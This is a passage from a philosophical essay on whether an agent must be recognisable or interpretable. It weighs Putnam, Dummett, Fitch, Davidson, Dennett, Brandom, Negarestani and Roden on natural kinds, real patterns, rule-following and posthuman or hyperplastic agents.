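The comparison with gold works only if agents have something in common. In *Is Semantics Possible?*, Putnam (1970) describes natural kinds as classes of things whose normal features are held together, or even explained, by "deep-lying mechanisms". Every piece of gold consists of atoms with 79 protons. It is much less clear what a person, a dog and a hyperplastic agent share. The only constant feature of a hyperplastic agent is its hyperplasticity, which people and dogs lack.

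Scylla can say that there is a shared nature that nobody has found. She may be right, but then she has no grounds for thinking that the hyperplastic being has it. Finding it would not help her either, because investigators could then look for it in the hyperplastic being, and they would have a new criterion of agency whether or not the being had it.

If agents have no common nature, Putnam's theory supports Charybdis. He says that if samples of water had turned out to have nothing important in common beneath the surface, something would have been water if and only if it had enough of the surface features. Some diseases are like this, because their typical cases share only a cluster of symptoms. If agency is also like this, anything without its familiar signs is not an agent.

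"Jade" is an intermediate case. It applies to two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, which look and feel alike but have quite different chemical compositions. Perhaps agency also has two or more natures, one in animals and another in, say, business firms. But this gives no reason to count a being that has none of them as an agent.

Another difficulty is that each sample belongs to many kinds at once. A woman opening a window is an agent, but she is also a primate and an object with mass, so "the same kind of thing as her" could mean any primate or any object with mass. Philosophers call this the qua problem, from the Latin for "as", because the speaker has to be pointing to her *as* something in particular.

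With water, Putnam handles this by supposing that the speaker means "this *liquid*", even if they don't say the word. It is hard to find a similar word for agency. "This agent" uses the concept that the sample was supposed to explain, "this living thing" excludes all robots, and "this system" may include everything. More samples help up to a point, since adding a dog shows that the kind is not limited to language users. But to show that agents need not be alive, we would have to add a non-living agent, and people disagree about whether there are any.

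Putnam concedes that the importance of a property depends on our interests. He thinks that if explorers found animals on Mars that looked just like tigers but had silicon-based chemistry, whether to call them tigers would depend on the context. Human interests may likewise help determine what counts as an agent, which concedes part of Charybdis's position. But they do not guarantee that anybody can identify every agent. Once our interest in chemistry has settled that "water" means H2O, a puddle on an unreachable planet either is H2O or isn't, whether or not we can find out.

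"Agent" may not be a word of this sort, however. Putnam allows that some words have a single known criterion. A hunter is just one who hunts, and nobody expects hunters to share a hidden nature. An agent may likewise be just one who acts. Scylla could then move the question to the verb "act", since Putnam treats the verb "grow" as a natural-kind word. A machine made to look like a lemon tree might produce what look like lemons, but they would not really grow. Perhaps things can likewise seem to act when they don't, or act without seeming to. But saying what all acting has in common is no easier than saying what all agents have in common.

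If "act" instead has a criterion we already know, such as doing something for the sake of an aim, some beings might meet it without anyone being able to check. A hunter who lived alone and left no trace would be an example. Such beings would be unrecognisable agents, so a version of the extension view would still hold. But a recognisable criterion would apply to them, and we would lack only the evidence that it did.

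### Whether we can understand the claim

The British philosopher Michael Dummett had a more basic objection to truths that nobody could recognise. He argued that people's understanding of a sentence must show in how they use it. Otherwise nobody could teach it to a child or find out whether two speakers meant the same by it. People can show that they understand "there is a dog in the garden" by looking in the garden and agreeing or disagreeing. To understand "that is an agent, though nobody could ever tell", Scylla has to know what it would be for this to be true. Dummett's challenge is to say what she could do to show that she knows it, since anything she does will be a response to something she can recognise.

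Putnam's example of Archimedes suggests part of an answer. If Archimedes had been ready to take back his judgement that a metal was gold after watching it behave strangely, he would have shown that he used the word for gold itself, not for whatever passed his tests. People correct their judgements about agents too. If a girl picks up what looks like a stick and finds that it is a stick insect, her correction shows that she thinks the insect was already moving about for its own purposes before she noticed it.

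But people make such corrections only when evidence turns up. If no possible observer could have evidence that something was an agent, nobody could have reason to correct a judgement about it, so we could not answer Dummett this way. Scylla could say instead that anyone who understands "agent" and "nobody could ever tell" can put the two together. A follower of Dummett would reply that she assumes what she needs to show, namely that what people learn from recognisable agents determines what it would be for an unrecognisable one to exist. Philosophers still disagree about whether this reply succeeds.

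### Why Fitch's proof does not help Scylla

It may seem that Scylla can avoid all this by a short argument from logic. In 1963 the American logician Frederic Fitch published a proof that if some truths are never known, then some truths cannot be known. It goes as follows:

1. Take a truth that nobody ever knows. Julius Caesar had either an even or an odd number of hairs when he died, and presumably nobody will ever know which. Let *p* be whichever of the two statements is true.
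2. Then "*p*, and nobody ever knows that *p*" is also true.
3. Suppose that somebody knew the whole of this sentence. That person would know both halves.
4. By knowing the first half, the person would know that *p*.
5. People can know only what is true, so the second half would have to be true as well, and nobody would ever know that *p*.
6. Steps 4 and 5 contradict each other. So nobody could know the sentence in step 2, although it is true.

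The proof shows that if some truth is never known, then not every truth is knowable. A defender of Scylla might hope that it also refutes Charybdis. Let *p* be the statement that a certain creature in an ocean trench is an agent, and suppose that *p* is true but nobody ever knows it. Then "the creature is an agent, and nobody ever knows that it is" is a truth that nobody could know.

But Charybdis holds only that somebody could recognise the creature as an agent, not that anyone could know this longer sentence. If a diver had gone down and recognised it, the diver would have known the first half of the sentence and the second half would have been false, so there would have been no contradiction. It is therefore consistent to say that every agent could be recognised and that some never are. To refute Charybdis, Scylla would need an agent that nobody could recognise without contradiction, and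 Fitch's proof does not provide one.

The proof does prevent Charybdis from deriving her view from the general principle that all truths are knowable. She could use a weaker principle, such as the philosopher Neil Tennant's, which applies only to truths that can be known without contradiction. "This is an agent" seems to be such a truth. But she would have to defend the weaker principle, or find some reason why agency in particular must be recognisable.

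### How far the view can be defended

The extension view is most interesting, and still defensible, if "unrecognisable" means not recognisable by humans. If agents share a nature, our samples of agents could link the word "agent" to that nature, and McGinn gives some reason to think we might not be able to understand it. We might then have no way of identifying an agent that lacked the usual signs. Another kind of mind might still understand that nature, because McGinn defines cognitive closure relative to a type of mind.

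Scylla can also defend the view if "unrecognisable" means not recognisable by any observer with feasible resources. A being might spread a single action over billions of years, so that no observer lasts long enough to see what it is doing. Its aims might be ordinary, and it could meet a criterion of agency that we already accept.

If "unrecognisable" means that no possible observer could recognise the agent under any description, the view has very little support. Better tests can detect false gold, other minds may grasp what ours cannot, and instruments may reveal what introspection misses, so these cases do not show that anything is unrecognisable in this sense. Dummett's challenge is also hardest to answer on this reading. This does not prove that such an agent is impossible, but Scylla still lacks a positive reason for believing in one.

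Even for human limits, Scylla has shown only that there could be agents we cannot recognise. She has no proof that such agents exist comparable to Euclid's proof that there is no largest prime, which guarantees that some primes are too long to write down, although nobody can produce an example.

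## The view that an agent must be interpretable

Defending the view that an agent must be recognisable takes more than doubts about the opposing view. Its defenders must explain why being an agent should depend on being recognisable when being gold does not. The usual explanation is interpretationism, the view that to have beliefs and aims is to be correctly interpretable as having them. If only things with beliefs and aims can act, then only interpretable things can act. Davidson and the American philosopher Daniel Dennett both held versions of interpretationism, but only Davidson thought that an agent needs a language, so they disagree about which unfamiliar beings could be agents.

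### How to interpret a stranger

Radical interpretation is hard because an interpreter needs to know what a stranger believes to work out what the stranger's words mean, and vice versa. Davidson (1973), in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, starts from the sentences that the stranger accepts as true, which an interpreter can often identify without knowing what they mean.

Davidson's example is a friend who sees a ketch sail past and says, "Look at that handsome yawl." Ketches and yawls are both two-masted boats that differ in where the smaller mast stands. The friend may have mistaken one for the other, or he may use the word "yawl" for boats that other people call ketches. If his eyesight is good and he has a clear view, he probably uses the word differently.

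Every sentence a complete stranger speaks raises this problem, so the interpreter has to start by assuming something about her beliefs. Davidson's solution is the principle of charity, by which the interpreter assumes that she is right about most things. If she utters the same few syllables whenever it rains and at no other time, he takes them to mean that it is raining. He can still decide later that she is wrong about something, perhaps because fog spoiled her view. But Davidson thinks the interpreter has to start with charity, because until he has matched many of her sentences with his own, he has no basis for calling any of them mistaken.

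In *One Hundred Years of Donald Davidson*, Amoretti, De Caro and Ervas explain that Davidson later divided the principle of charity in two. Correspondence requires the interpreter to treat the speaker's beliefs as largely true, and coherence requires the interpreter to treat the speaker as largely rational. According to *The Relevance of Radical Interpretation*, the interpreter must also often take the speaker's beliefs to be about whatever the interpreter thinks causes them. A belief that there is a dog in the road has many causes, including the dog, the light it reflects and events in the eye. Davidson holds that triangulation, an interaction between speaker and interpreter, determines which of these causes the belief is about.

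This last idea is especially useful to Charybdis. If interpreters help to determine what beliefs are about, then interpretation does not only detect existing beliefs, the way a laboratory test detects gold.

### Languages that nobody could translate

In a 1973 lecture, Davidson argues against the idea that other groups might think in concepts so different from ours that no translation is possible. He associates a set of concepts with a language, or with several languages that speakers can translate into one another. He asks whether there could be a language of which we could translate no significant part.

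Davidson first considers a very short argument: any evidence that we could not interpret some activity in our language would also be evidence that the activity was not speech. He thinks this is unsatisfactory as it stands, because it amounts to declaring that only what we can translate counts as a language. He believes this claim is true, but he wants to derive it from other premises.

Davidson looks for a way to test whether something is a language without relying on translation. One suggestion is that a language organises the world or our experience. Davidson replies that organising something means arranging its parts, as when somebody organises a closet by moving the shoes and shirts. To say that an alien language arranges the same shoes and shirts as ours, we must already be able to match some of its words with our own. Another suggestion is that a language, or the theory its speakers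 hold, fits all possible evidence. Davidson argues that this just means the theory is true. An untranslatable language would then be one whose speakers hold a largely true theory that we can't translate.

The argument now depends on what we understand by truth. Davidson relies on the logician Alfred Tarski, who proposed a condition that any satisfactory theory of truth for a language must meet. For each sentence of the language, the theory must imply a statement such as "'Schnee ist weiss' is true if and only if snow is white". The second half translates the German sentence into the language of the theory. Davidson thinks this condition captures our best idea of truth. He concludes that we do not understand truth in a language independently of translation, and so can make no sense of "largely true but not translatable".

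Until its last step, Davidson's argument is about what could entitle us to call something a language. He then uses the claim about truth to draw a conclusion about which languages there could be, but the claim doesn't quite support it. Tarski's condition specifies what a theory *in English* must do for German sentences. Speakers of an untranslatable language could state a theory of truth for it in their own language, with each sentence serving as its own translation. We couldn't state that theory, but it isn't obvious why that should make their sentences any less true. A follower of Davidson can answer that we don't know what we mean when we call those sentences true. Even if he is right, this would limit what we can sensibly assert without showing that such speakers don't exist.

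Davidson's conclusion is similarly cautious. He writes that we could not "be in a position to judge" that others had radically different concepts or beliefs. He also refuses to conclude that all speakers share a single set of concepts, because if we can't make sense of the claim that their concepts differ, we can't make sense of the claim that they are the same either. Charybdis wants to conclude that an unreadable being is not an agent, but Davidson's argument supports only the weaker claim that we could never be justified in calling it one, which Scylla already accepts.

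### From language to action

To apply to agents in general, the argument has to connect language with action. Part of the connection comes from Davidson's account of reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* describes what he calls a primary reason, a belief and a desire that together explain an action. Helen's belief about the murder and her desire to see the killer caught are an example. Davidson's essay "Thought and Talk", which Roden summarises in the 2017 chapter, then connects belief with language. Together with the lecture on conceptual schemes, these ideas give roughly the following argument:

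1. Whoever acts does so because of a belief and a desire.
2. To believe something is to hold it true, and this requires understanding that one could be mistaken.
3. Understanding this requires the concept of belief.
4. Nobody can have the concept of belief without being able to attribute true and false beliefs to others.
5. Attributing beliefs to others requires a shared language.
6. So every agent has a language.
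7. We could translate a significant part of any language.
8. So we could interpret every agent.

Step 7 carries over the gap between what we can justifiably call a language and what is one. The earlier steps also exclude dogs. Davidson points out that we say a dog knows its master is home. But if the master is also the president of the bank, does the dog know that the president of the bank is home? Davidson thinks we have no real idea how to settle such questions or make sense of them, and he takes this to show how little sense we can make of thought without speech.

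The example is weaker evidence that dogs lack beliefs than it seems, because a dog may have no beliefs about bank presidents and still expect the man who feeds it. Step 2 is also doubtful. A dog that digs for a bone, finds nothing and starts again a metre to the left seems to have corrected a mistake, although it probably has no concept of a mistake. A defender of Davidson can reply that the dog only changed its behaviour and never thought that it had believed something false, but must then explain why having beliefs requires the ability to think that.

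In *Rational Animals*, Davidson asks what makes an animal, or anything else, rational. He proposes that it is having propositional attitudes, such as believing or hoping that it will rain. He declines to decide whether dolphins or apes qualify, or whether computers fail to be rational only because of their origin. So his criterion does not require an agent to have any particular body. But it makes language a condition of agency, which fits Charybdis poorly. Most people easily recognise a dog as an agent, so a view on which dogs do not act cannot be based on recognisability alone.

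### Nagel and the permanent nine-year-olds

Thomas Nagel defends the view that there could be realities we could never conceive in *The View from Nowhere* (1986), and he counts Davidson among the philosophers who deny it. Edward (2009) sets out the dispute in *Nagel on Conceivability*.

Nagel asks us to consider people with a permanent mental age of nine. We understand truths, for instance in mathematics, that they will never be able to conceive. Other beings might be as far above us as we are above these people, and might understand truths that we can't. If one of these people argued that nothing could lie beyond the reach of minds like his, he would be wrong, and it is hard to see why the same argument would be better when we make it.

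Edward objects that Nagel only explains why his own view is intuitive, and doesn't discuss Davidson's reason for departing from it, which was a claim about truth and translation. This is a fair complaint about Nagel's procedure, but Davidson's claim still faces the objection about speakers who have their own theory of truth.

Davidson can give a better answer with his distinction between total and partial failures of translation. He accepts that some words in one language may match nothing in another. We can make sense of these partial failures because we can translate most of what surrounds them. The permanent nine-year-olds can talk with us about food, weather, toys and people's feelings, and this is how we know that they don't follow the mathematics. Their case supports the possibility of beings whose thoughts we could only partly understand, but not of beings we could not understand at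 all.

Edward adds another reply on Davidson's behalf. Imagine a child who knows how to play chess and asks why a player has resigned. The others explain that the player's opponent could force checkmate in four moves. They use only words the child knows and show the moves on the board, but he can't follow, and tests suggest that he never will. His language can express this truth even though he can't grasp it. Superior beings might likewise have thoughts that somebody could translate into English but no human could understand. Davidson can therefore hold that every language is translatable without holding that we could grasp every truth.

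Someone might ask how we could check a translation we don't understand. An interpreter could learn the words from the beings' simpler remarks and then combine them, just as the chess players' explanation combines words the child already knows. But then the interpreter would also know from those remarks that the beings were agents. Together, the two replies deal well with superior beings who sometimes say simple things, but they don't settle whether there could be beings who never do.

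Scylla could try to reach such beings by a series of small steps. Davidson considers a version in which we can translate Saturnian but not Plutonian, and the Saturnians can translate Plutonian. He asks how we would know that the Saturnians were translating. They might tell us so, but we would then wonder whether we had understood them correctly.

This reply seems too quick. Suppose the Saturnians have used their word for "agent" correctly in thousands of cases we could check, from spiders to lawyers. When they apply the same word to the Plutonians, we have ordinary testimony that the Plutonians are agents. We might doubt it, but no more than a patient doubts a doctor's report on a scan the patient can't read. We could therefore have good reason to call a being an agent even if it were impossible for us to interpret.

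### The intentional stance

Dennett's version of interpretationism can count dogs as agents. *True Believers* (Dennett 1981) compares three ways of predicting what something will do. Someone who takes the physical stance uses the thing's physical make-up and the laws of physics. Someone who takes the design stance assumes that it will do what it is designed to do, as most people do when they rely on an alarm clock without knowing how it works. Someone who takes the intentional stance treats it as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe, given its situation, and what it ought to want, and then predicts that it will do what serves those wants.

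Dennett claims that something has beliefs if and only if people could predict its behaviour reliably and extensively by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. It doesn't need language, and he applies the method to birds, spiders, clams and chess computers. He considers the objection that the method would also work for a lectern, if we said that it believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there. Dennett replies that the method adds nothing in this case, because we already knew that the lectern would stay put.

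One might object that the intentional stance adds something in the other cases only because we are bad at using physics to predict behaviour. Dennett discusses a version of this objection, which he credits to Robert Nozick, in which Martians can predict everything humans do from the movements of particles, without ever needing to think about beliefs or desires. If having beliefs means being predictable from the intentional stance, we may seem to have beliefs only for observers as limited as ourselves.

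Dennett thinks the Martians would miss an objective pattern, however well they predict the particles. They can predict exactly how a stockbroker's fingers will move as he telephones an order for 500 shares of General Motors. But they wouldn't see that he could have placed the order with many other movements, or that a different broker could have placed it, with much the same effect on the market.

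He also describes a contest in which a human and a Martian predict what will happen next. A woman answers the telephone and learns that her husband is bringing his boss home to dinner within the hour. She asks him to pick up some wine on the way. A human who overhears her predicts that a car will arrive with two people and a bottle. The Martian can make the same prediction only by calculating a vast number of interactions, including the braking that prevents a collision five miles away, and the human's success looks like magic to him.

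The Martians are much better physicists than we are, yet they fail to recognise that humans are agents. Agency therefore doesn't depend on what observers actually notice or on how clever they are. But the Martians could recognise us as agents. Dennett argues that beings who observe, theorise and communicate must treat themselves as having beliefs and aims. The Martians therefore have the concepts they need, and have only failed to apply them to us.

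### A pattern in nine hundred dots

The reply to Nozick assumes that a pattern can exist when nobody notices it. Dennett (1991) explains this in *Real Patterns* with simple pictures. Each has ten rows of ninety dots, and in each row ten black dots alternate with ten white ones, so that five black bars appear. A computer then adds noise by changing some of the dots. At 1% noise the bars are obvious, and at 50% nobody can see them.

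Sending one of these pictures by giving the colour of every dot always works, and takes 900 bits, or yes-or-no answers. For a clean picture, sending the rule for the bars and a list of the exceptions takes far fewer. Dennett proposes that a pattern is real if some description of the data takes fewer bits than copying the data out, "whether or not anyone can concoct it".

One can calculate how many bits the rule saves. Ten bits are enough to identify any one of 900 dots, because ten yes-or-no answers can distinguish 1,024 things. In information theory, the minimum average number of bits needed to specify all the exceptions is 900 × [−*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*)], where *p* is the proportion of changed dots. Dennett doesn't give these figures, but they follow from his noise levels.

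| Noise | Dots that break the rule | Bits needed to list them one by one | Fewest bits, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9 | 90 | 73 |
| 10% | 90 | 900 | 422 |
| 25% | 225 | 2,250 | 730 |
| 33% | 297 | 2,970 | 823 |
| 50% | 450 | 4,500 | 900 |

Dennett describes listing the exceptions one by one, but this method already saves no bits at 10% noise. With a better code, the bars remain a real pattern up to 33% noise, provided that the rule takes fewer than 77 bits. At 50% the rule is useless, because the exceptions alone take as many bits as the whole picture.

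However, Dennett's noise was only pseudo-random. It came from a short computer program that produces random-looking digits, and he notes that anybody with the program could reproduce them exactly. The picture with 50% noise may therefore have a short description, consisting of the rule for the bars, the program and the program's starting number. If these take fewer than 900 bits together, the picture contains a real pattern by Dennett's criterion, though nobody could see it by looking.

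This is awkward for Dennett, who also says that a pattern is by definition a candidate for recognition and that an indiscernible pattern is somehow self-contradictory. He can remove the conflict by requiring only that some possible observer could discern the pattern, even if that would take more resources than any real observer has. An observer with unlimited time could try every description shorter than 900 bits and would eventually find one that produced the picture. There are more than 10²⁷⁰ such descriptions, so no real observer could finish the search.

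### An agent in plain view

Bars on a page don't act, so having a short description is not enough for agency. Dennett moves closer to agency with the Game of Life, in which each cell of a grid is either on or off. At every step, a cell stays as it is if exactly two of its eight neighbours are on, is on if exactly three are, and is otherwise off. In principle, a designer could build a working computer from shapes that move around this grid, and program it to play chess against itself. Dennett cites William Poundstone's estimate that one such machine, which could also copy itself, would need about ten trillion cells. With cells a millimetre wide, it would fill a screen three kilometres across, and a viewer far enough away to see all of it would see only a hazy glow.

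Everything about this machine is open to view, yet an observer could use the rule to predict every cell perfectly and never suspect that anything was playing chess. Another observer who guessed what the machine was doing could predict its next move by asking what a good player would do. Recognition would depend on guessing the right hypothesis. Dennett compares the observer to a cryptographer looking at a new piece of cipher text.

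If a chess program counts as an agent, the example fits Scylla, because it shows how thoroughly an agent might escape notice. It also fits Charybdis, because some hypothesis makes the machine's behaviour predictable, and on Dennett's view this is why the machine counts as having aims. Without any such hypothesis, Dennett would have no reason to distinguish the machine from a screen full of noise.

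Dennett allows that more than one interpretation of an agent can succeed. Two people might interpret a woman called Ella differently and both predict her behaviour well, although they disagree about whether she will order steak or lobster. He thinks there might be no deeper fact about which of them is right about her real beliefs. This matters less for recognising agents than for interpreting them, since both people take Ella to be an agent.

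### Who has to be able to interpret an agent

Charybdis's view can be stronger or weaker, depending on whether it requires an agent to be recognisable by us, by an ideal interpreter or by some possible interpreter.

If an agent must be recognisable by us, a being is not an agent if we can't translate its language, its aims are too complicated for us or its actions take too long for us to follow. This also excludes hyperplastic agents, if Roden is right that humans could not interpret them. Davidson's claim about translation into our own language supports this version of the view, but this version is the hardest to believe. If the people around her were the only possible judges, a brilliant woman they could never make sense of would not be an agent. Dennett rejects the idea that something could have beliefs from one observer's point of view and lack them from a cleverer observer's.

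An ideal interpreter would be perfectly rational and, on the description Roden considers, would know all the relevant facts about behaviour. It could follow aims far beyond human intelligence and actions that take a billion years. But this version of the view excludes agents whose acts never affect their behaviour. A permanently paralysed man who silently counts to a hundred seems to do something, and an interpreter who knew only about behaviour would miss it. This version may also exclude hyperplastic agents if the ideal interpreter is an improved human who still explains everything by beliefs and desires. Roden's complaint that nobody has said what makes something an interpreter also applies here.

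The weakest version of this view requires only that some possible being could interpret the agent in some vocabulary. It allows for hyperplastic agents that understand one another in their own idiom, and for any agent that can recognise itself, since that agent would be its own interpreter. It rules out only agents that cannot recognise themselves and whose states and behaviour have no order from which any possible observer could tell what they were doing.

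This version needs to restrict what counts as interpreting. Otherwise, somebody could read the movements of a cloud as a game of chess by using a codebook that assigns a chess position to each shape the cloud takes. The codebook would be at least as long as a list of the shapes, so the reading would neither shorten the description of the cloud nor help predict its movements. Geometry Matters summarises the philosopher Tyler Millhouse's stricter criterion for patterns, on which a pattern is less likely to be real the more complex an interpretation it requires. A restriction like this stops the weakest version from making everything an agent. The possible interpreter must also work from evidence. If we could imagine a being that always knew which things were agents, every agent would be recognisable by definition, and Scylla would have nothing to deny.

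With these restrictions, the weakest version differs from the extension view mainly on agents that no possible observer could recognise under any description. Scylla has little support for such agents.

The two views may also disagree about whether being recognisable is what makes something an agent. Scylla could accept that every agent could be recognised by some possible observer, perhaps because acting always leaves traces, and still deny that this is what makes it an agent. Charybdis has to say that it is. Dennett's definition of a real pattern helps her less than one might expect, because on his account a pattern's being real doesn't depend on whether anybody can describe it.

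## The view that agency depends on giving and asking for reasons

Dennett's test for beliefs and aims is easy to pass. A frog that catches flies and a robot that finds its way through a maze both pass it, because people can predict them by treating them as rational agents. The American philosopher Robert Brandom thinks this account is incomplete because it takes the interpreter for granted. Interpreting a frog is an act that requires thoughts about the frog. According to Roden's 2017 chapter, Brandom concludes that we can't understand what it is to attribute aims until we understand what makes a being able to attribute them.

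Brandom's own theory, in *Making It Explicit* (1994), makes full agency depend on belonging to a community whose members hold one another to what they say and do. This is a more demanding form of the recognisability view, because an agent must also be able to recognise other agents.

### Keeping score

Brandom thinks that frogs and maze-running robots have aims only in a borrowed sense. A frog's movements are about flies because an interpreter takes them that way, just as the ink in a diary means something because people write and read it. But some beings must have aims and thoughts whose content doesn't come from an interpreter. If every interpreter's thoughts got their content from a further interpreter, no interpreter would have any content to give.

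According to Brandom, beings who give and ask for reasons are those who keep score on one another's commitments and entitlements. A woman who says that a ball is red commits herself to its being coloured. Others can ask how she knows, and she is entitled to her claim if she saw the ball in good light. A parrot might say "red" just as reliably when it sees red things, but it doesn't treat itself or anyone else as committed to anything. People can also commit themselves to doing things. If the woman says she will shut the gate, others can hold her to it and ask for her reasons if she leaves it open.

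Each member of the community keeps a separate score. In Roden's example, somebody sees a masked figure in a red costume climbing a skyscraper and is entitled to say that Spiderman is climbing it. If she doesn't know that Spiderman is Peter Parker, she isn't entitled to say that Peter Parker is climbing it, although a listener who does know would draw that conclusion from what she said.

Brandom calls beings who can assess reasons in this way sapient, and beings that can only respond differently to different things around them sentient. It isn't obvious which beings this distinction excludes from agency. Roden points out in the 2018 paper that if only sapient beings act, then almost no nonhuman animals do. If frogs act in a second-class way, then posthumans might too, and we could learn nothing from Brandom's theory about what such posthumans would be like.

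### Wennemann and Negarestani on posthumans

On Wennemann's Kantian view, posthumans must meet a similar condition, because only persons who share in a community are agents. A robot could meet this condition, but a solitary being that answered to nobody could not. The condition is plausible for moral responsibility, since we don't blame a frog for eating a rare fly, but it is less plausible for action. A one-year-old who repeatedly throws her spoon on the floor is acting, although she can't yet justify it by shared norms.

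The philosopher Reza Negarestani draws on Brandom for a related view of intelligence. His essay *The Labor of the Inhuman I* (2014) distinguishes sentience, a biological category, from sapience, a rational one. In his book *Intelligence and Spirit* (2018), he rejects the idea of an "unbounded posthuman intelligence". He complains that people who believe in such an intelligence never explain what it means to call something intelligent. Le (2019), who sides with Negarestani's opponent Nick Land, quotes this complaint in the review *Spirit in the Crypt*.

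Negarestani makes the complaint more fully in *An Outside View of Ourselves as a Toy Model AGI*, a talk on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a hypothetical artificial agent with at least all the capacities of a human one. He argues that some people tie general intelligence so closely to human biology that no machine could have it, while others make the notion so thin that it no longer classifies or explains anything. The second group starts from abilities that are common in nature, such as simple problem-solving, and assumes that enough of them add up to general intelligence. In *Reengineering Philosophy*, a conversation with his editor, Mackay, Negarestani replies that piling up learning algorithms doesn't produce standards for judging one's own beliefs or systematic ways of revising them.

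Negarestani thinks that general intelligence requires at least the ability to revise oneself, assess values, act on objective knowledge and deal deliberately with others, even if only by threats and plotting. In another passage quoted by Le, he says that stories about superintelligence simply assume powers such as autonomy and organised goal-seeking, which require self-knowledge. This point applies well to the hyperplastic agent and its Agenda.

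Negarestani also argues that people who dismiss human reason as a merely human concern are likely to carry other human traits into their picture of the alien without noticing. He compares them to the physicist Ludwig Boltzmann, who tried to explain why heat processes run in only one direction. The laws governing molecular collisions work equally well forwards and backwards. But Boltzmann assumed that the molecules' velocities were unrelated before a collision and not after it, so his description already contained the direction of time that he wanted to explain.

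On this view, an intelligence need not resemble us in body or experience. In an e-flux essay, Negarestani sets only a minimum condition, an integrated set of cognitive and practical abilities that any suitable mechanism could provide. An intelligence that meets this condition could produce successors that surpass it in every respect.

The objection that the concept is too thin succeeds against Roden's final position, which no longer rules out even a phone in a ditch as an agent. It is weaker against his earlier concept of a self-maintaining system, which classifies things well without mentioning reasons, and against Scylla, who can say that agents have a definite nature we haven't found.

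*The Child Is the Parent of the Geist* (Moynihan, 2019), a sympathetic review of Negarestani's book, describes the dispute as one between intelligence as "the power to be correct" and intelligence as "mere power". Being correct requires a standard, and Roden's main objection to Brandom concerns where the standards come from.

### Plus and quus

Brandom can't say that people follow a standard only when they have its rule explicitly in mind, because they would need a further rule for applying that one, and so on without end. He also rejects the idea that standards exist independently of what people do, and Roden agrees, because it is hard to see how animals like us could have learned of them. A simpler idea is that a standard is just a regularity in behaviour. Following a rule would then mean behaving as the rule describes.

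Brandom rejects this too, for a reason that Saul Kripke found in Wittgenstein. Suppose that a girl has only ever added numbers smaller than 57. We can define an operation called "quus" as follows:

- *x* quus *y* = *x* + *y*, if *x* and *y* are both smaller than 57
- *x* quus *y* = 5, otherwise

All her answers so far fit both plus and quus. If somebody now asks her about 68 and 57, the correct answer is 125 if she has been following plus, and 5 if she has been following quus. Her past behaviour doesn't determine which. Answering 125 would rule out quus, but not a similar rule with a higher limit. Infinitely many rules will fit her answers, however many sums she does.

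More evidence can sometimes distinguish real rules that seemed to fit the same cases. *Promethean and Posthuman Freedom* (Roden 2019) describes an old rule of composition that a melody should follow a large leap with a step in the other direction. The music researcher David Huron found that melodies tend to return towards the middle of their range. They usually turn back after a leap to the edge of the range, but not after a leap that lands near the middle. Statistics can therefore distinguish these two rules. But they can't exclude every other rule that fits the same melodies, and they describe what composers did, which may not be what composers should have done.

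Another suggestion is that the rule depends on what the girl is disposed to answer, including for sums she will never do. But people are also disposed to make mistakes. If she tends to forget to carry the one when she is tired, she is adding badly, not correctly following some other rule. If her dispositions set the standard, every such answer would be right.

The philosophers C.B. Martin and John Heil reply that a disposition can be real even when something prevents it from showing, as when packing foam stops a fragile glass from breaking. Tiredness might likewise block the girl's disposition to add. Roden calls their case very interesting in a note but doesn't answer it, and he limits his conclusion to dispositions understood as facts about what somebody would do. His argument against Brandom therefore depends on a premise he only partly defends, although Brandom can't exploit this without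 changing his own theory.

### The ticket-taker

Brandom himself proposes that standards come from people treating one another's actions as correct or incorrect. He accepts that creatures without language existed before creatures with it, and that the change has a natural explanation. So the first such treatment must have been something that creatures without language could do. His simplest model is a ticket-taker who opens the door to people with tickets. The ticket-taker makes the ticket permission to enter by treating it as permission. Punishments and other sanctions could have established the first standards in a similar way.

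Roden follows two critics of Brandom, Dennett and the philosopher Anandi Hattiangadi, in replying that opening a door is behaviour too, so it also fits many rules. Suppose that the ticket-taker lets in a man with a ticket. This is what we would expect under any of these rules:

- Everybody may enter.
- People with tickets may enter if they were born within five miles.
- Nobody may enter, with or without a ticket, and the ticket-taker has made a mistake.

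In a harsher example from Hattiangadi, John and Emma live before there is any language. John points at something and makes the sounds "That's red", and Emma kicks him. Her kick would be the same whether she was punishing him for breaking a rule about blue things or one about "grue" things (Goodman's invented word for things that are green if examined before a certain date and blue otherwise). If Emma can think "he used the wrong word", she kicked him for something definite. But then she already has thoughts with definite content, which is what Brandom wanted to explain.

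### Two attempts at repair

A defender of Brandom could say that which rule the ticket-taker enforces depends on how an interpreter would understand the behaviour. Perhaps the ticket-taker enforces a rule about tickets because members of our own community would properly interpret the behaviour that way, or because an ideally rational interpreter who knew all the facts about the behaviour would. Presumably, neither interpreter would attribute the rule about birthplaces to the ticket-taker.

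Hattiangadi objects that this misses the purpose of the model, which was to show how creatures without thoughts about rules could come to have them. Roden adds that the theory now relies on an interpreter without explaining what qualifies a being as one. Brandom had made the same complaint about Dennett. In the 2018 paper, Roden calls this a doubling of the subject. The theory explains one agent by its participation in social practices, but to explain those practices it needs a second agent, the interpreter, which it leaves unexplained. Roden later makes the same objection to the philosopher Ray Brassier, who also holds that free action consists in following shared rules.

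The philosopher Joseph Heath tries to do without an outside interpreter. In his model, one person acts in a certain way and expects another to respond with a sanction. The second person tends to sanction certain actions, and the first recognises this. If the two settle into a single pattern over time, Heath thinks we are entitled to say that they have a norm.

Roden uses Hattiangadi's argument against this as well. Expecting a sanction is already a thought about something, and so is recognising that another person tends to impose one. Without such thoughts, the pair would be like two pendulum clocks on the same beam, which gradually synchronise but have no norms.

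Roden allows that Heath's model may work if the two already have some powers of this kind. This concession matters because many people would say that a dog expects its dinner. If animals had expectations before there were norms, Heath could explain how norms developed from them. But then some creatures had thoughts about things before anyone gave or asked for reasons. That would contradict Brandom's explanation of where such thoughts come from and remove his reason for treating an animal's aims as borrowed.

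### What the objection proves

Roden's objection is that interpretationism is unilluminating, not that it is false. We do interpret one another, but we can't tell from this ability what interpreting consists in or what other forms it could take. In his terms, our practices of interpretation are "dark", like the fine detail of what we hear and see.

This conclusion is fair, but it is weaker than it may sound, because a condition can be necessary even if nobody can explain how anything came to meet it. Nobody knows exactly how the first cells arose, but that is no reason to think a bacterium could do without a membrane. Agents might likewise need shared norms even if Brandom can't explain where norms come from. Roden has shown that Brandom's theory, as it stands, gives us no good reason to believe all posthuman agents would have language or belong to communities, but he has not shown that there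 could be agents without them.

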